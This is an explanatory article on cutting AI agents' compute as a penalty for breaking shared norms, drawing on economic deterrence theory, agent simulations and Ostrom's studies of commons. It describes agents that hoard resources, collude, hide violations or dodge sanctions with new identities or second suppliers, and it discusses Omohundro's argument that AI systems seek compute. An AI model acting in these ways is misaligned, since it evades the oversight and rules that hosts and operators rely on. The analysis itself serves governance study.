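# Withholding compute as a sanction for enforcing norms among AI agents

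## What it means to withhold compute from an AI agent

Withholding compute means punishing an AI agent by reducing the processing it can use. An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions to pursue a goal. Today it is usually a large language model with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Compute is the processing the model needs to run, measured in tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), processor time, or credits that buy either. Most agents run on compute that someone else supplies, so the supplier can give an agent less when it breaks a rule.

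In a hypothetical case, a retailer, a haulier and a furniture maker each run an agent on a shared platform that allocates unloading slots at a warehouse. The three companies have agreed that no agent will reserve slots it is unlikely to use, and the platform gives every agent 2 million tokens a day. One morning the retailer's agent reserves forty slots, uses twelve and releases the rest too late for anyone else to take them. The haulier's agent reports this. The platform confirms the report from its log and gives the retailer's agent only 1 million tokens a day for the next week.

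Four parties matter here besides the agent. The retailer is the operator, which runs the agent and usually pays for its compute. The other two agents are peers of the first. The company that runs the platform is the host, which keeps the records and applies the rules. The host gets its compute from a provider, which might be a cloud firm or a model developer that sells access to its models.

The agreement about slots is a norm, a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow. The halved allowance is a sanction, a loss that somebody imposes on an agent because they believe it has broken a norm. The agent might stop hoarding because it expects to lose by doing it again, which is deterrence. Or it might keep trying to hoard but manage less of it with the smaller allowance, which is incapacitation. Either would reduce the number of hoarded slots, so that count alone can't show which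 one happened.

A compute sanction is imposed on an AI agent already at work among other agents, after that agent commits an offence. It differs from the limits that governments and AI companies argue over, which concern how much compute a firm or a state may use to train new models and so restrict what people may build.

### What an agent uses up, and who supplies it

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model surrounded by modules for memory, planning and tool use. All three use compute. Each further planning step usually requires another call to the model. Recent memory is part of the text that the model rereads at each call, so a longer history uses more tokens. A tool call can use processor time on another machine, or money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets budgets for agents in much the same units. Its example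 limits include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and 5 dollars of external cost.

Few companies that sell agents own the underlying models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only the leading AI companies and the Chinese developers ran models of their own. Most of the agents relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Nine of the 30 let users choose among providers, which would make losing access to any one provider less disruptive.

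A cut also does less harm when some of the allowance was going unused. Suppose one reservation takes 20,000 tokens of checking and messaging. A daily allowance of 2 million tokens then covers 100 reservations, and 1 million covers 50. A retailer that needs 30 a day loses nothing when the platform halves its allowance from 2 million to 1 million.

Ye and Tan limited the compute of agents that had done nothing wrong, and performance fell slightly in one experiment and considerably in another. In the first, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the pair used 3,461 tokens on average and solved 52.9% of the problems. With no token limit and up to six rounds, it used 34,606 tokens on average and solved 60.0%, but the difference in problems solved was not statistically significant. In the second, a model solved 86% of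 50 logic puzzles when it had a medium level of reasoning and 90 seconds, and 70% when it had no extended reasoning and 30 seconds. Part of that drop came from the shorter time limit, since 26% of those attempts ran out of time, against 10% with the longer limit. These results show what an agent can still do with less compute, but not whether it would behave better to get its compute back.

### The ladder of compute sanctions

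A host or provider can take compute away by degrees. From the mildest form to the most severe:

1. Lower priority. The agent's requests wait behind those of other agents. Providers can already rank requests in this way: Google's *Priority inference* describes priority, standard, flex and batch tiers, and sends priority requests to queues for critical work. If nobody else is waiting, the agent loses nothing.
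2. A slower rate. The agent can use only so many tokens, or make only so many requests, per minute. Its daily total may stay the same. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rate limits as the step after a warning for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Contributions cost an agent very little, and delay puts some of the cost back.
3. A smaller budget. The agent gets fewer tokens or credits for the day or the task, as in the warehouse case.
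4. A smaller model. The agent keeps its allowance but must spend it on a weaker model. Something close to this exists in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a practitioner's guide, the system sends requests that look like risky cyber activity to a model with less skill in that area, and shows the user a notice.
5. Suspension. The agent gets no compute for a fixed period. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers that suspicious activity can cost them access to certain models for a time.
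6. Permanent exclusion.

This order of severity is approximate. If the warehouse releases its slots at six in the morning and they are gone within minutes, slowing an agent down does as much damage as suspending it. An agent given a weaker model may handle bookings well but fail at a hard negotiation.

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. The argument for them rests partly on the problems with a single penalty. *Institutional AI* (2026), a framework for governing groups of agents, considers a scheme in which any violation brings suspension for a fixed time. The scheme needs only about three settings: a detection threshold, a duration, and a list of what the agent may not do while suspended. But a small pricing anomaly might bring the same penalty as systematically manipulating a market. Cautious agents might avoid legitimate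 conduct, while aggressive ones might accept occasional suspensions as part of doing business. The framework therefore proposes an intermediate warning state with closer monitoring and minor restrictions.

That argument is plausible but still mostly untested. Johnson simulated 100 agents under the knowledge-base protocol, but the graduated sanctions were never applied. The experiments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) used only one penalty, removal from the platform.

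### How a compute cut differs from other penalties

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts sanctions into three classes. The paper is about collusion, meaning cooperation that the system's designers do not want, but the classes fit other offences too. Score penalties lower an agent's reward or rating. Capability sanctions reduce what the agent can do, for example by closing a communication channel, shortening its planning horizon, or revoking a tool. Participation sanctions restrict whom the agent can deal with. They range from limiting it to low-value dealings, to removing it for a fixed period, to banning it permanently.

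Withholding compute is not on their list of sanctions, and it does not fit neatly into one class. The first four rungs of the ladder are closest to capability sanctions. For example, cutting an agent's tokens has much the same effect as shortening its planning horizon. Suspension and exclusion are participation sanctions. Where an agent's success is measured in the same credits that buy its compute, taking credits away also lowers its score.

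A fine lowers an agent's score but leaves the agent as capable as before, so it works only if the score affects the agent's choices. In the simulated marketplace of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), an automatic regulator warns an offender, then fines it 2, 4 and 6 points of utility in turn, and then bars it from producing or trading for three rounds. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a variant with a similar penalty, in which agents pay a deposit on entry and forfeit part of it when they break a rule. Cutting an agent's compute can reduce harm even when the agent gives the loss no weight, because the cut limits what the agent can do.

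Loss of reputation affects an agent only if other parties act on it. Idowu and colleagues describe a trust score that makes an agent less likely to win valuable transactions, provided somebody consults the score. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that every agent dealing with a proven offender reduce the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, then restore it once the offender has made amends. The paper treats the effect of other agents' disapproval on an agent's later conduct as unknown.

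Taking away a tool can be a much more precise sanction than taking away compute. The warehouse host could remove the retailer's agent's power to reserve slots and still let it cancel them or answer messages. Halving the agent's tokens would reduce everything it does, including useful work. It may not even stop the offence, because reserving an unneeded slot takes a single short call, while working out a fair exchange with the haulier takes many. An agent short of tokens could drop the negotiation first and keep hoarding slots.

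Retraining aims to change an agent's disposition by altering the numerical weights that determine the model's behaviour. Only someone who controls those weights can do this, and it affects every agent that runs on the altered model. For agents that learn as they operate, punishment and training can be the same thing. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error. The rule the programs used to update their strategies included a penalty, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

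Language-model agents mostly do not learn in that way while they work. They find out about a sanction if somebody puts it into the text they read. *Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment on simulated markets that shares its main title with the governance framework, did this explicitly. One firm, run by the model GPT-5 Mini, received a notice that its status was "penalised", that the penalty rate was 100% of profits, that it had paid $3,028.20 so far, and that two clean rounds would bring relief. Without such a notice, an agent with half its tokens cannot connect the shortage with anything it did. Johnson adds that many agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next, so an agent punished in one round may have no record of it in the next. The protocol therefore has the system enforce each restriction directly, and lets agents and operators look up their standing.

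### Caps, slowdowns and prevention

Many agents run short of compute without having broken any norm. Ye and Tan report that in late 2025, two of the four agents in an engineering team's research system were stuck for eleven days in a loop of asking each other for clarification, which cost $47,000. The obvious remedy is a spending cap, and Ye and Tan's framework halts an agent once it has used up its budget. The halt can come late because the system can count the tokens a call used only after the call ends. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. Ye and Tan contrast this kind of halt with a sanction. Their agents typically exist for only one task, so Ye and Tan assign responsibility to whoever divided up the budget.

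Withholding compute is a sanction if the agent would have kept the compute by following the norm. If the agent would have lost it anyway, the loss is a cap or a traffic rule. OpenAI's *Priority processing* explains that customers whose traffic climbs too fast may see some fast requests drop to standard speed. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that a check can slow down an answer, and that a notice of a check is not by itself a finding that the user broke the rules. The name of a measure does not reliably show whether it is a sanction. *Soft-Label Governance* uses "circuit breaker" for a freeze on an agent whose violations have piled up, which is a sanction. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses the same term for triggers that stop failures from spreading through a market, which need not involve blame.

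Malfunction is a harder case, because a broken agent can harm its peers as much as a hostile one. Johnson would quarantine a broken agent by giving its votes less weight and moving its contributions to the back of the queue, without adding to its record of offences. Random errors would suggest a fault, while a systematic bias would suggest bad intent. If nobody repairs the agent before the quarantine expires, it moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions.

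Prevention makes the forbidden action impossible, so there is nothing to punish. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents, all running on xAI's Grok models, in which the agents could rob or intimidate one another and set fire to buildings. Under the strictest rules, software checked each action before it took effect and blocked all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues for prevention wherever it is feasible, because a driver in enough of a hurry may choose to break the rule and pay the fine. An agent may likewise choose to accept a compute cut that leaves it able to offend again.

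Prevention works only if the software can recognise the offence in advance. The warehouse platform can refuse a twenty-first reservation, but it cannot predict at six in the morning which slots the retailer will need by noon, or detect whether a message to the haulier is misleading. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that their own system has the same limit with misleading messages. Sanctions matter most for norms whose violations software cannot recognise in advance.

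### Who can cut the supply, and what the evidence must settle

The party that sees the offence often does not control the compute. The warehouse host has the log of reservations, but if the retailer buys its tokens directly from a model developer, the host can ration only what passes through its own platform. The developer sees the requests but does not know what happened to the slots. Someone would have to report the offence to the developer, and the developer would have to trust the report. Withholding compute may also affect the wrong agents. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms, the only options are to stop all of a customer's agents or none of them.

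Whether withholding compute can enforce norms among AI agents depends partly on whether someone detects the violation and attributes it to the right agent, which requires gathering and checking evidence. It also depends on whether the loss changes what the agent does next. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town of AI agents, sanctioned agents went on as before, though one agent, instructed in its profile to provoke conflict, committed most of the crimes. A third question is whether the agent or its operator can get around the loss, for instance with a new identity or a second supplier.

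The fourth question is whether agents might collude. Peers could share their own compute allowances with a punished agent, keep quiet about its offences, or jointly accuse a rival that has done nothing wrong. The last question is who may impose the sanction. If the furniture maker had also hosted the warehouse platform, it would have been judging agents that compete with its own for slots.

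## When a cut in compute should change behaviour: the theory

The standard economic account of deterrence treats an offence as a choice like any other. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders stand to gain and lose different things from other people, but their basic motives need not differ. An agent that compares outcomes this way keeps to a norm if the chance of punishment, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the gain from breaking it. The relevant chance is that somebody proves the violation, since the agent loses nothing from a suspicion that leads to no cut.

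Hosts also punish agents that have done nothing wrong. Let p be the chance that the host sanctions a guilty agent, f the chance that it sanctions an innocent one, L the loss and G the gain from the violation. A violator expects G − pL. A compliant agent expects −fL, because it may lose compute anyway. Compliance is the better choice when

(p − f)L > G.

False positives therefore weaken deterrence, because they take away part of the reward for behaving well.

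Suppose an agent gets 1,000 credits a day, earns a net 0.2 from each, and can gain 100 by breaking a norm. The host punishes offenders by halving their budget for two days, so an offender loses 1,000 credits and the 200 they would have earned. If the host catches 30% of violations and never punishes the innocent, the expected loss is 60, and the agent still gains by violating. A four-day cut doubles the loss to 400 and the expected loss to 120, which is enough to deter the agent. But if the host also punishes 5% of innocent agents, violating raises the chance of punishment by only 0.25 (p − f). Violating then adds 100 to the agent's expected loss, which equals the gain, so the agent is indifferent.

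The host can make up for weak evidence with longer cuts, but innocent agents then lose more compute when they are wrongly punished. With G = 100 and p = 0.3, the break-even points are as follows.

| Chance of punishing an innocent agent (f) | Loss at which the agent is indifferent | Days on half budget | Expected loss of an innocent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 4 | 20 |
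| 0.10 | 500 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |

In the last row, an innocent agent's expected loss is twice the gain from a violation. If f reaches 0.3, no cut of any length deters violations, because guilty and innocent agents are equally likely to be punished. The example also assumes every credit is equally valuable. A real agent could drop its least valuable work first, so losing half its budget would probably reduce its earnings by less than half.

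In Becker's model, an enforcer can spend less on detection by raising the penalty. Offenders who care only about the average loss respond the same way to a 3% chance of losing 4,000 as to a 30% chance of losing 400, and convicting fewer of them costs less. A host can't raise the penalty very far, because an agent can lose at most the compute it would otherwise have used. If the agent in the example has three days of work left, it loses 600 under complete suspension. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.05, that deters only violations worth less than 150. An agent on its last task has almost nothing to lose, and an operator with a second supplier loses only the cost of switching.

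Punishment can also leave society worse off, and Becker adds this loss to the harm from offences and the expense of catching offenders. The loss from a fine is small because somebody else receives the money. The loss from prison is larger because the prisoner suffers and others pay for guards and buildings. A compute cut resembles a fine if the warehouse platform gives the retailer's withheld tokens to the haulier, who benefits from them. It is more like prison if the processors sit idle while the retailer's deliveries run late.

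### Deterrence, incapacitation and selection

Deterrence works only if the agent, before acting, knows the norm and the penalty, expects the penalty to follow from the violation, gives the loss some weight, and can choose differently.

Incapacitation requires none of this. Becker notes that replacing fines with imprisonment would reduce offences at least for a time, because people in prison cannot commit them. A compute cut has the same effect only if the offence needs more compute than the agent has left, and hoarding slots needs very little. If the violation in the example takes 50 credits, it earns 2 per credit, which is ten times what ordinary work earns, so after a cut the agent would give up ordinary work first.

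A cut in compute could also reduce violations through selection. Agents that lose their compute drop out and others replace them, so no agent has to understand the sanction or change its conduct. For this to work, agents must differ in how readily they break norms, offenders must lose more compute than the rest, and the newcomers must resemble the survivors. If every agent runs on the same model with the same instructions, replacing one with another does not change how often norms are broken.

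Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a form of selection into a simulated fishery. Each round, an agent's wealth rises by its catch and falls by a fixed amount of consumption. The agent also pays a penalty if a peer punishes it and a fee if it punishes a peer. An agent whose wealth drops below zero starves and leaves the simulation. In a version with ten agents that followed programmed rules and copied successful peers, cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off at round 15. The fee is a problem for selection because it can starve the agents that enforce the norm. The simulation also does not test whether starvation improves the population, because it counts the first death as a collapse.

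A host could separate the effects of deterrence and incapacitation by experiment. If it announces a cut but never imposes one, any fall in violations must come from deterrence. If it reduces budgets without telling the agents why, any immediate fall is more likely to come from incapacitation, and violations should rise again when the host restores the budgets.

### Whose loss it is

Becker's offender decides to commit the crime, gains from it and suffers the punishment. With AI agents, a different party can fill each of these roles. In the warehouse, the retailer's agent hoarded the slots and the retailer benefited. Cutting the agent's tokens might mainly delay deliveries to the retailer's customers.

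Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system that pursues a goal, whether winning at chess or finding a cure for a disease, would therefore try to acquire and keep computing power, even if nobody had designed it to. The prospect of losing compute would give such a system a reason not to violate a norm.

Omohundro's argument is weaker for an agent that follows a prompt. If the agent is told to book the cheapest slots this morning, a smaller compute allowance tomorrow doesn't affect the task. The operator could write the allowance and the penalty into the prompt and tell the agent to protect its supply. The agent might then act as though it valued compute, but only while that instruction stood. Experiments are needed to show whether language-model agents respond to such penalties. Where the argument does hold, an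 agent that values compute highly also has more reason to hide its violations or look for compute elsewhere.

Operators seem easier to deter because they usually pay for the compute and can rewrite the prompt, add checks or replace the agent. But they can prevent only the violations they can foresee. Idowu and colleagues warn that when nobody can trace collusion to particular agents, sanctions may unfairly penalise organisations for behaviour they did not program. An operator that cannot prevent violations may accept the cuts as part of doing business, perhaps running fewer agents that each offend as often as before.

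Losses to customers deter the operator only if the customers complain or leave. Suppose the four-day cut in the example costs 400, but 300 of that falls on customers. At p = 0.3, the operator's own expected loss is 30, less than the 100 it gains from the violation.

A model of bird's-nest harvesting in Malaysia also shows that it matters who bears the loss. Swiftlets build edible nests in caves, and they tend to leave places where harvesters take nests that still hold eggs or chicks. A careless harvester therefore loses future nests without anyone having to watch or punish. Nakamaru and Onuma (2020), in *Ecological feature benefiting sustainable harvesters in socio-ecological systems*, found that this loss was enough to make careful harvesting more profitable in the short run when each harvester had exclusive use of part of the cave, provided that the birds eventually came back to the cave.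 The loss then fell on the harvester who had driven them away. It was not enough when anyone could harvest anywhere. A compute allowance that several operators share has the same weakness as the open cave, since one operator's agent can trigger a cut that affects all of them.

### Who pays for enforcement

Catching the offender also takes effort and compute. Suppose that stopping a hoarder would save ten other agents 10 units of compute each, and that one of them would have to use 15 units to gather the evidence. The group would gain 85 units from a report, but the agent that filed it would lose 5. Each agent therefore does better if another reports. This problem is called second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from enforcement while leaving the work to others.

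The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated norm enforcement in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). A player who broke the norm gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. A player who saw the offence could give up 2 points to take 9 from the offender, and successful strategies spread to the next generation. Willingness to punish tended to decline because punishers lost points, and then violations spread. Axelrod next added a "metanorm", under which players could also punish anyone who saw a violation and let it pass. The norm then held. But in 2005 José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model and found that they could reverse this result by running it for longer or slightly changing its parameters.

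A shared enforcement fund has the same problem, because members can leave others to pay into it. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* cites a model by Perc in which players interact only with their neighbours. In this model, punishment from a common fund lasted only if players who refused to pay into it faced sanctions too.

*Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) describes a possible way to keep such a fund going. In its model, a group must reach a minimum number of contributors or risk losing everything, as with climate change. Some members contribute, some contribute and also pay a tax to fund punishment, and some do neither. When the fine grew with the number of non-contributors, cooperation rose, but the number of members paying the tax hardly changed. More members paid the tax when it also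 grew with the number of non-contributors, because it was then low while most members were contributing. When the risk was low, groups with this graduated fine and tax reached their target more than three times as often as groups with a fixed fine and tax.

A compute host can avoid part of this problem because it already keeps the logs and may even save money by withholding tokens. Nakamaru and Onuma cite models in which the punisher loses nothing by excluding an offender from the group, though they add that monitoring still takes a lot of resources. Finding and proving the violation is likely to be a host's main expense too.

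A norm can be reliably enforced and still be harmful. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their model, people who punish both offenders and those who fail to punish can stabilise almost any behaviour, including one that harms the group, as long as being punished is worse for the individual than conforming. Agents with the power to cut one another's compute could use it to enforce a rule against lying, or equally a rule that nobody undercuts an agreed price.

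### Why penalties might start small

The condition (p − f)L > G gives the size of loss that deters a single violation, but does not by itself favour penalties that grow with repeated violations. One reason to start with small penalties is that hosts make mistakes. Suppose a host checks each agent daily for two weeks, wrongly finds a violation by a compliant agent on 5% of days, and catches a persistent offender on 30%. If a single finding means permanent exclusion, the compliant agent has a 51% chance of being excluded. If exclusion follows only the fourth finding, that chance falls to about 0.4%, while the persistent offender still has about a 64% chance of exclusion. These figures assume that errors are independent. A detector that repeatedly misclassifies the same agent's ordinary work would still move that agent towards exclusion.

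Another reason to impose larger penalties for larger offences is marginal deterrence, a term that goes back to Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). If reserving twenty unneeded slots already brings permanent exclusion, an agent that has decided to hoard might as well reserve forty. A larger penalty for reserving forty gives it a reason to stop at twenty.

Agents also differ in how much they lose from a given cut. Halving an agent's budget of 1,000 credits reduces its earnings by 100 a day if each credit earns 0.2, and by 500 a day if each earns 1. A host that does not know an agent's earnings can start with a small cut and see whether it is enough. *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (Iwasa and Lee, 2013) argues formally from differences of this general kind. According to Couto and colleagues, fines that grew with the offence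 could maximise the total payoff in that model, but the model was static and left out the cost of punishing.

Other models give conflicting results. *Strict or Graduated Punishment* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) lets players cooperate to varying degrees. Couto and colleagues report that strict punishment worked better in that model when players were connected in a network, and suggest that which kind works better may depend on the dilemma. *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024) let penalties evolve among learning agents that shared a resource, and graduated sanctions emerged when a simulated social planner set the policy. The models also differ in what makes the penalty grow. In Couto and colleagues' model, it grows with the number of offenders in the group, so their result is little evidence about the effect of raising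 the penalty for one agent that keeps offending.

Graduated penalties also have a clear drawback, which is that an agent that plans to offend only once faces only the first penalty. If that is the two-day cut in the example, the agent still gains from the violation, however severe the later penalties would be. An agent that can return under a new identity may never face them.

### Software agents suspended from a shared resource

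A simulation from 2012 comes closer to a compute sanction, because it penalised agents by withholding the resource they shared. It built on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage common-pool resources, such as fisheries, which many people use and can exhaust. Ostrom drew eight design principles, including graduated sanctions, from the arrangements that lasted. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of them into formal rules for software agents.

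The rules are written in the Event Calculus, a logical language for describing how events change what is true. An agent's request for resources counts only if the agent is a member, has not already made a request in that round, and has a sanction level of zero. If a monitor reports that an agent took more than its allocation, that agent's offence count rises by one. The head, the agent in charge, can then raise the offender's sanction level, and the offender's requests no longer count. The head can later reset the sanction level to zero, but this does not change the offence count. A successful appeal lowers both the sanction level and the offence count by one.

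In the simulation, 100 members and 20 outsiders drew on a pool of up to 10,000 units, which refilled at rates that changed every 50 steps. A first offence barred a member from requesting resources for 5 steps, a second for 10 and a third for 15, and a fourth led to exclusion. In the main test of sanctions, half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their share, and others took the wrong amount by accident. Pitt and colleagues ran each set of rules 100 times and added up what the agents obtained from the pool. The maximum possible was about 2.002 million units.

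| Rules in force | What happened | Resource obtained (thousands of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, allocation and voting | Four-fifths of runs exhausted the pool before step 140 | 765 |
| The same, plus monitoring and exclusion for a first offence | Very few runs exhausted the pool, but well over 50 members were excluded | 1,000 |
| The same, but with graduated sanctions | No run exhausted the pool, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
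| The same, plus appeals | Very few runs exhausted the pool, and still more members stayed | 1,581 |

Replacing immediate exclusion with graduated suspension raised the total by more than half. Much of the benefit came from keeping members who had broken the rule by accident. Allowing appeals kept more of them, but sometimes excused deliberate offenders, who then had less reason to change.

The simulation by Pitt and colleagues cannot support their conclusion that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution of this kind. They assumed that withholding a resource changes behaviour, because they programmed the agents so that a suspension could lead them to comply more closely. The monitor also knew exactly how much each agent had taken, whereas a host judging whether a message was misleading will have weaker evidence.

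The findings on how much compute to spend on monitoring depend less on how agents respond to punishment. Each check on a member used 50 units from the shared pool. At the higher rate, the monitor checked 10 members per step and used 500 units, when the members together were requesting about 4,500. When half the members broke the rules on purpose and none did so by accident, this monitoring raised the total from 606 to 1,306 thousand units. When all members complied, the same monitoring exhausted the pool before step 150 in every run, and the total fell from 1,987 to 405 thousand. Checking a tenth as often gave 1,829 thousand with compliant members but only 734 thousand when half of them cheated. A host that uses language models to watch other agents would face a similar choice, since the watchers need compute too.

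## Field studies of graduated sanctions

The farmers and villagers in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) could respond to a penalty however they liked, unlike the simulated agents of Pitt and colleagues. Some communities in the book had managed the same pastures, forests or canals for centuries. Much of the later interest in graduated sanctions comes from this book.

Ostrom and her colleagues worked mostly from other people's fieldwork. Their bibliography listed nearly 5,000 studies, but they kept a much smaller set in which a researcher had spent long enough in one place to describe the resource, its users, their rules and the results. For the chapter that presents the design principles, Ostrom deliberately picked institutions that had endured while others had failed. The institutions she chose governed mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation canals in Spain and the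 Philippines. A later chapter covers failures and fragile cases, including fisheries in Turkey and Nova Scotia and irrigation projects in Sri Lanka.

The rules themselves differed widely, so Ostrom based the eight design principles on what lay behind them:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users may take is related to what they must contribute.
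3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users. They are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. People who break the rules are likely to receive graduated sanctions from other users, from officials who answer to the users, or from both.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
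8. In larger systems, users organise all this in several layers.

The fifth principle makes the penalty depend "on the seriousness and context of the offense". It does not mention repeat offenses, though in the book Ostrom describes Japanese penalties that rose with an offender's record and expects monitors to be harsher with people who keep breaking the rules. She called the list of principles speculative and was not yet willing to argue that they were necessary.

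The fines in these communities were surprisingly low, rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender could gain. In the condition (p − f)L > G, L was smaller than G, so the fine could not deter anyone who considered only the money, even if monitors caught every offender. Ostrom argues that most users comply as long as they believe that others do too. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows that monitors catch people, which gives the offender more reason to believe that the neighbours are complying. The offender also loses some reputation. A heavy fine on somebody who broke a rule once in an emergency might only cause resentment.

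### Fines in Spain and exclusion in Japan

Farmers on a canal in Valencia take water in a fixed order. At each turn, a farmer may use as much as the crops need but must not waste any. The farmers elect a syndic from among themselves to run the canal and fine offenders. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral. They question the parties without lawyers and decide at once. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

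The most detailed early records come from Castellón, which had a similar system. Officials there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Roughly 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 opportunities a year to steal, so the recorded thefts came to 0.8% of the 25,000 opportunities. The guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would raise the rate to only 3.2%. The ordinances allowed high fines, but offenders usually paid only a few pennies.

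Castellón is weak evidence for penalties that rise with repeat offences. About a third of the people fined in a year had more than one offence, and some had more than five, but Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2019), in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, note that none of these repeat offenders received a large punishment. They also report that the severity of punishment was unrelated to the offender's social status, whereas Ostrom quotes the historian Thomas Glick's view that fines probably varied with ability to pay.

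Three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, had a system much closer to graduated sanctions. Ostrom describes them using Margaret McKean's research. The villages closed their common forests and meadows except at set times, and most hired "detectives" who patrolled in pairs on horseback. A detective could settle an occasional offence by demanding cash or sake. The village also kept the illegal harvest, and offenders had to pay to get their tools and horses back. These fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the seriousness of the offence and how readily the culprit made amends. The villages occasionally used the final sanctions, ostracism and banishment.

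Officials also had some freedom to judge the rule itself. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people, among them the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school. A host that finds most of its agents breaking the same norm might likewise ask whether the norm is good before cutting any agent's compute.

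Exclusion can also enforce bad norms. Ramseyer and Rasmusen's *Ostracism in Japan* examines court cases brought by people whose communities had shut them out. Japanese communities have ostracised people for stealing millet and potatoes, but also for publicising election fraud.

### When the penalty is the water itself

Cutting off a farmer's water is the closest human parallel to withholding compute, and many irrigation systems have some power to do it. In the *zanjeras* of the northern Philippines, farmers build and maintain canals together in return for land and water. Their by-laws usually let the association suspend or expel a member who breaks the rules and confiscate the member's land. This is a serious threat because many landless people nearby would like to join. Ostrom describes a federation of nine zanjeras in which each working member owed about 39 days of labour in 1980, partly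 to rebuild a dam that the river destroyed every year. Members turned up for about 94% of the required days. The usual penalty for absence was a fine, and in five of the nine associations members paid every fine in full. Ostrom gives no figure for suspensions or expulsions.

Alicante, in Spain, had a system that resembles compute credits. Holders of water rights received scrip for irrigation time, in amounts from a third of a minute to an hour, and could sell it to other farmers. At three of the rotations each year, holders had to pay the irrigation community's charges when they applied for scrip. Anyone who did not pay presumably had to buy scrip from others or go without water.

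Modern rules give similar powers. According to the Water Education Foundation's *Irrigation district may refuse water delivery to rule violators*, a California appellate court ruled that an irrigation district may stop delivering water to anyone who breaks its reasonable rules. Irrigation regulations collected by the UN food agency, FAO, let a minister terminate a farmer's licence for a breach, on the manager's recommendation and after a committee has confirmed it.

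Rules that allow communities to cut off an offender's water are much better documented than cases where they did so. Where records show what happened to offenders, communities often took something other than water. *Equal water, level tempers* (Down To Earth, 1994) describes how members of the farmer-run Chherlung canal in Nepal could go to the house of an offender who had not paid a fine, take the cooking pots and sell them.

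Donna and Espín-Sánchez provide the most detailed evidence, from the Spanish town of Mula. An auctioneer there sold river water in three-hour units, usually every week. A farmer could steal water by opening the gate beside the field, but the flooded plot was easy to spot. The irrigation community's tribunal heard 282 cases between 1851 and 1948 and found the defendant guilty in 175. Offenders paid for the stolen water plus a fine, which averaged about 5 pesetas and was normally no more than 25, about a labourer's weekly wage. In a 1906 case the tribunal fined the defendants 2 pesetas each because it was their first offence, and warned that the next fine would be larger. Repeat offenders paid 20 to 25 pesetas, about 15 more than first offenders for the same offence.

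Convicted farmers could go on buying water at the auction, even in the weeks before they had paid the fine. A ban on buying it would have been a much harsher penalty. Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that this leniency was a form of insurance. Poor farmers could not borrow, and their fruit trees might die in a drought. With a small first fine, a farmer who had run out of cash could steal water, save the trees and pay later. The larger second fine discouraged people from stealing whenever it suited them.

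The fines fit this account. Defendants with the title Don, a sign of wealth, paid about 7 pesetas more than others. Fines were about 5 pesetas lower when the victim was a Don, who could probably spare the water more easily. There is less evidence for escalation, since only seven cases involved repeat offenders. Higher second fines may have kept that number low, or few farmers may have wanted to steal twice.

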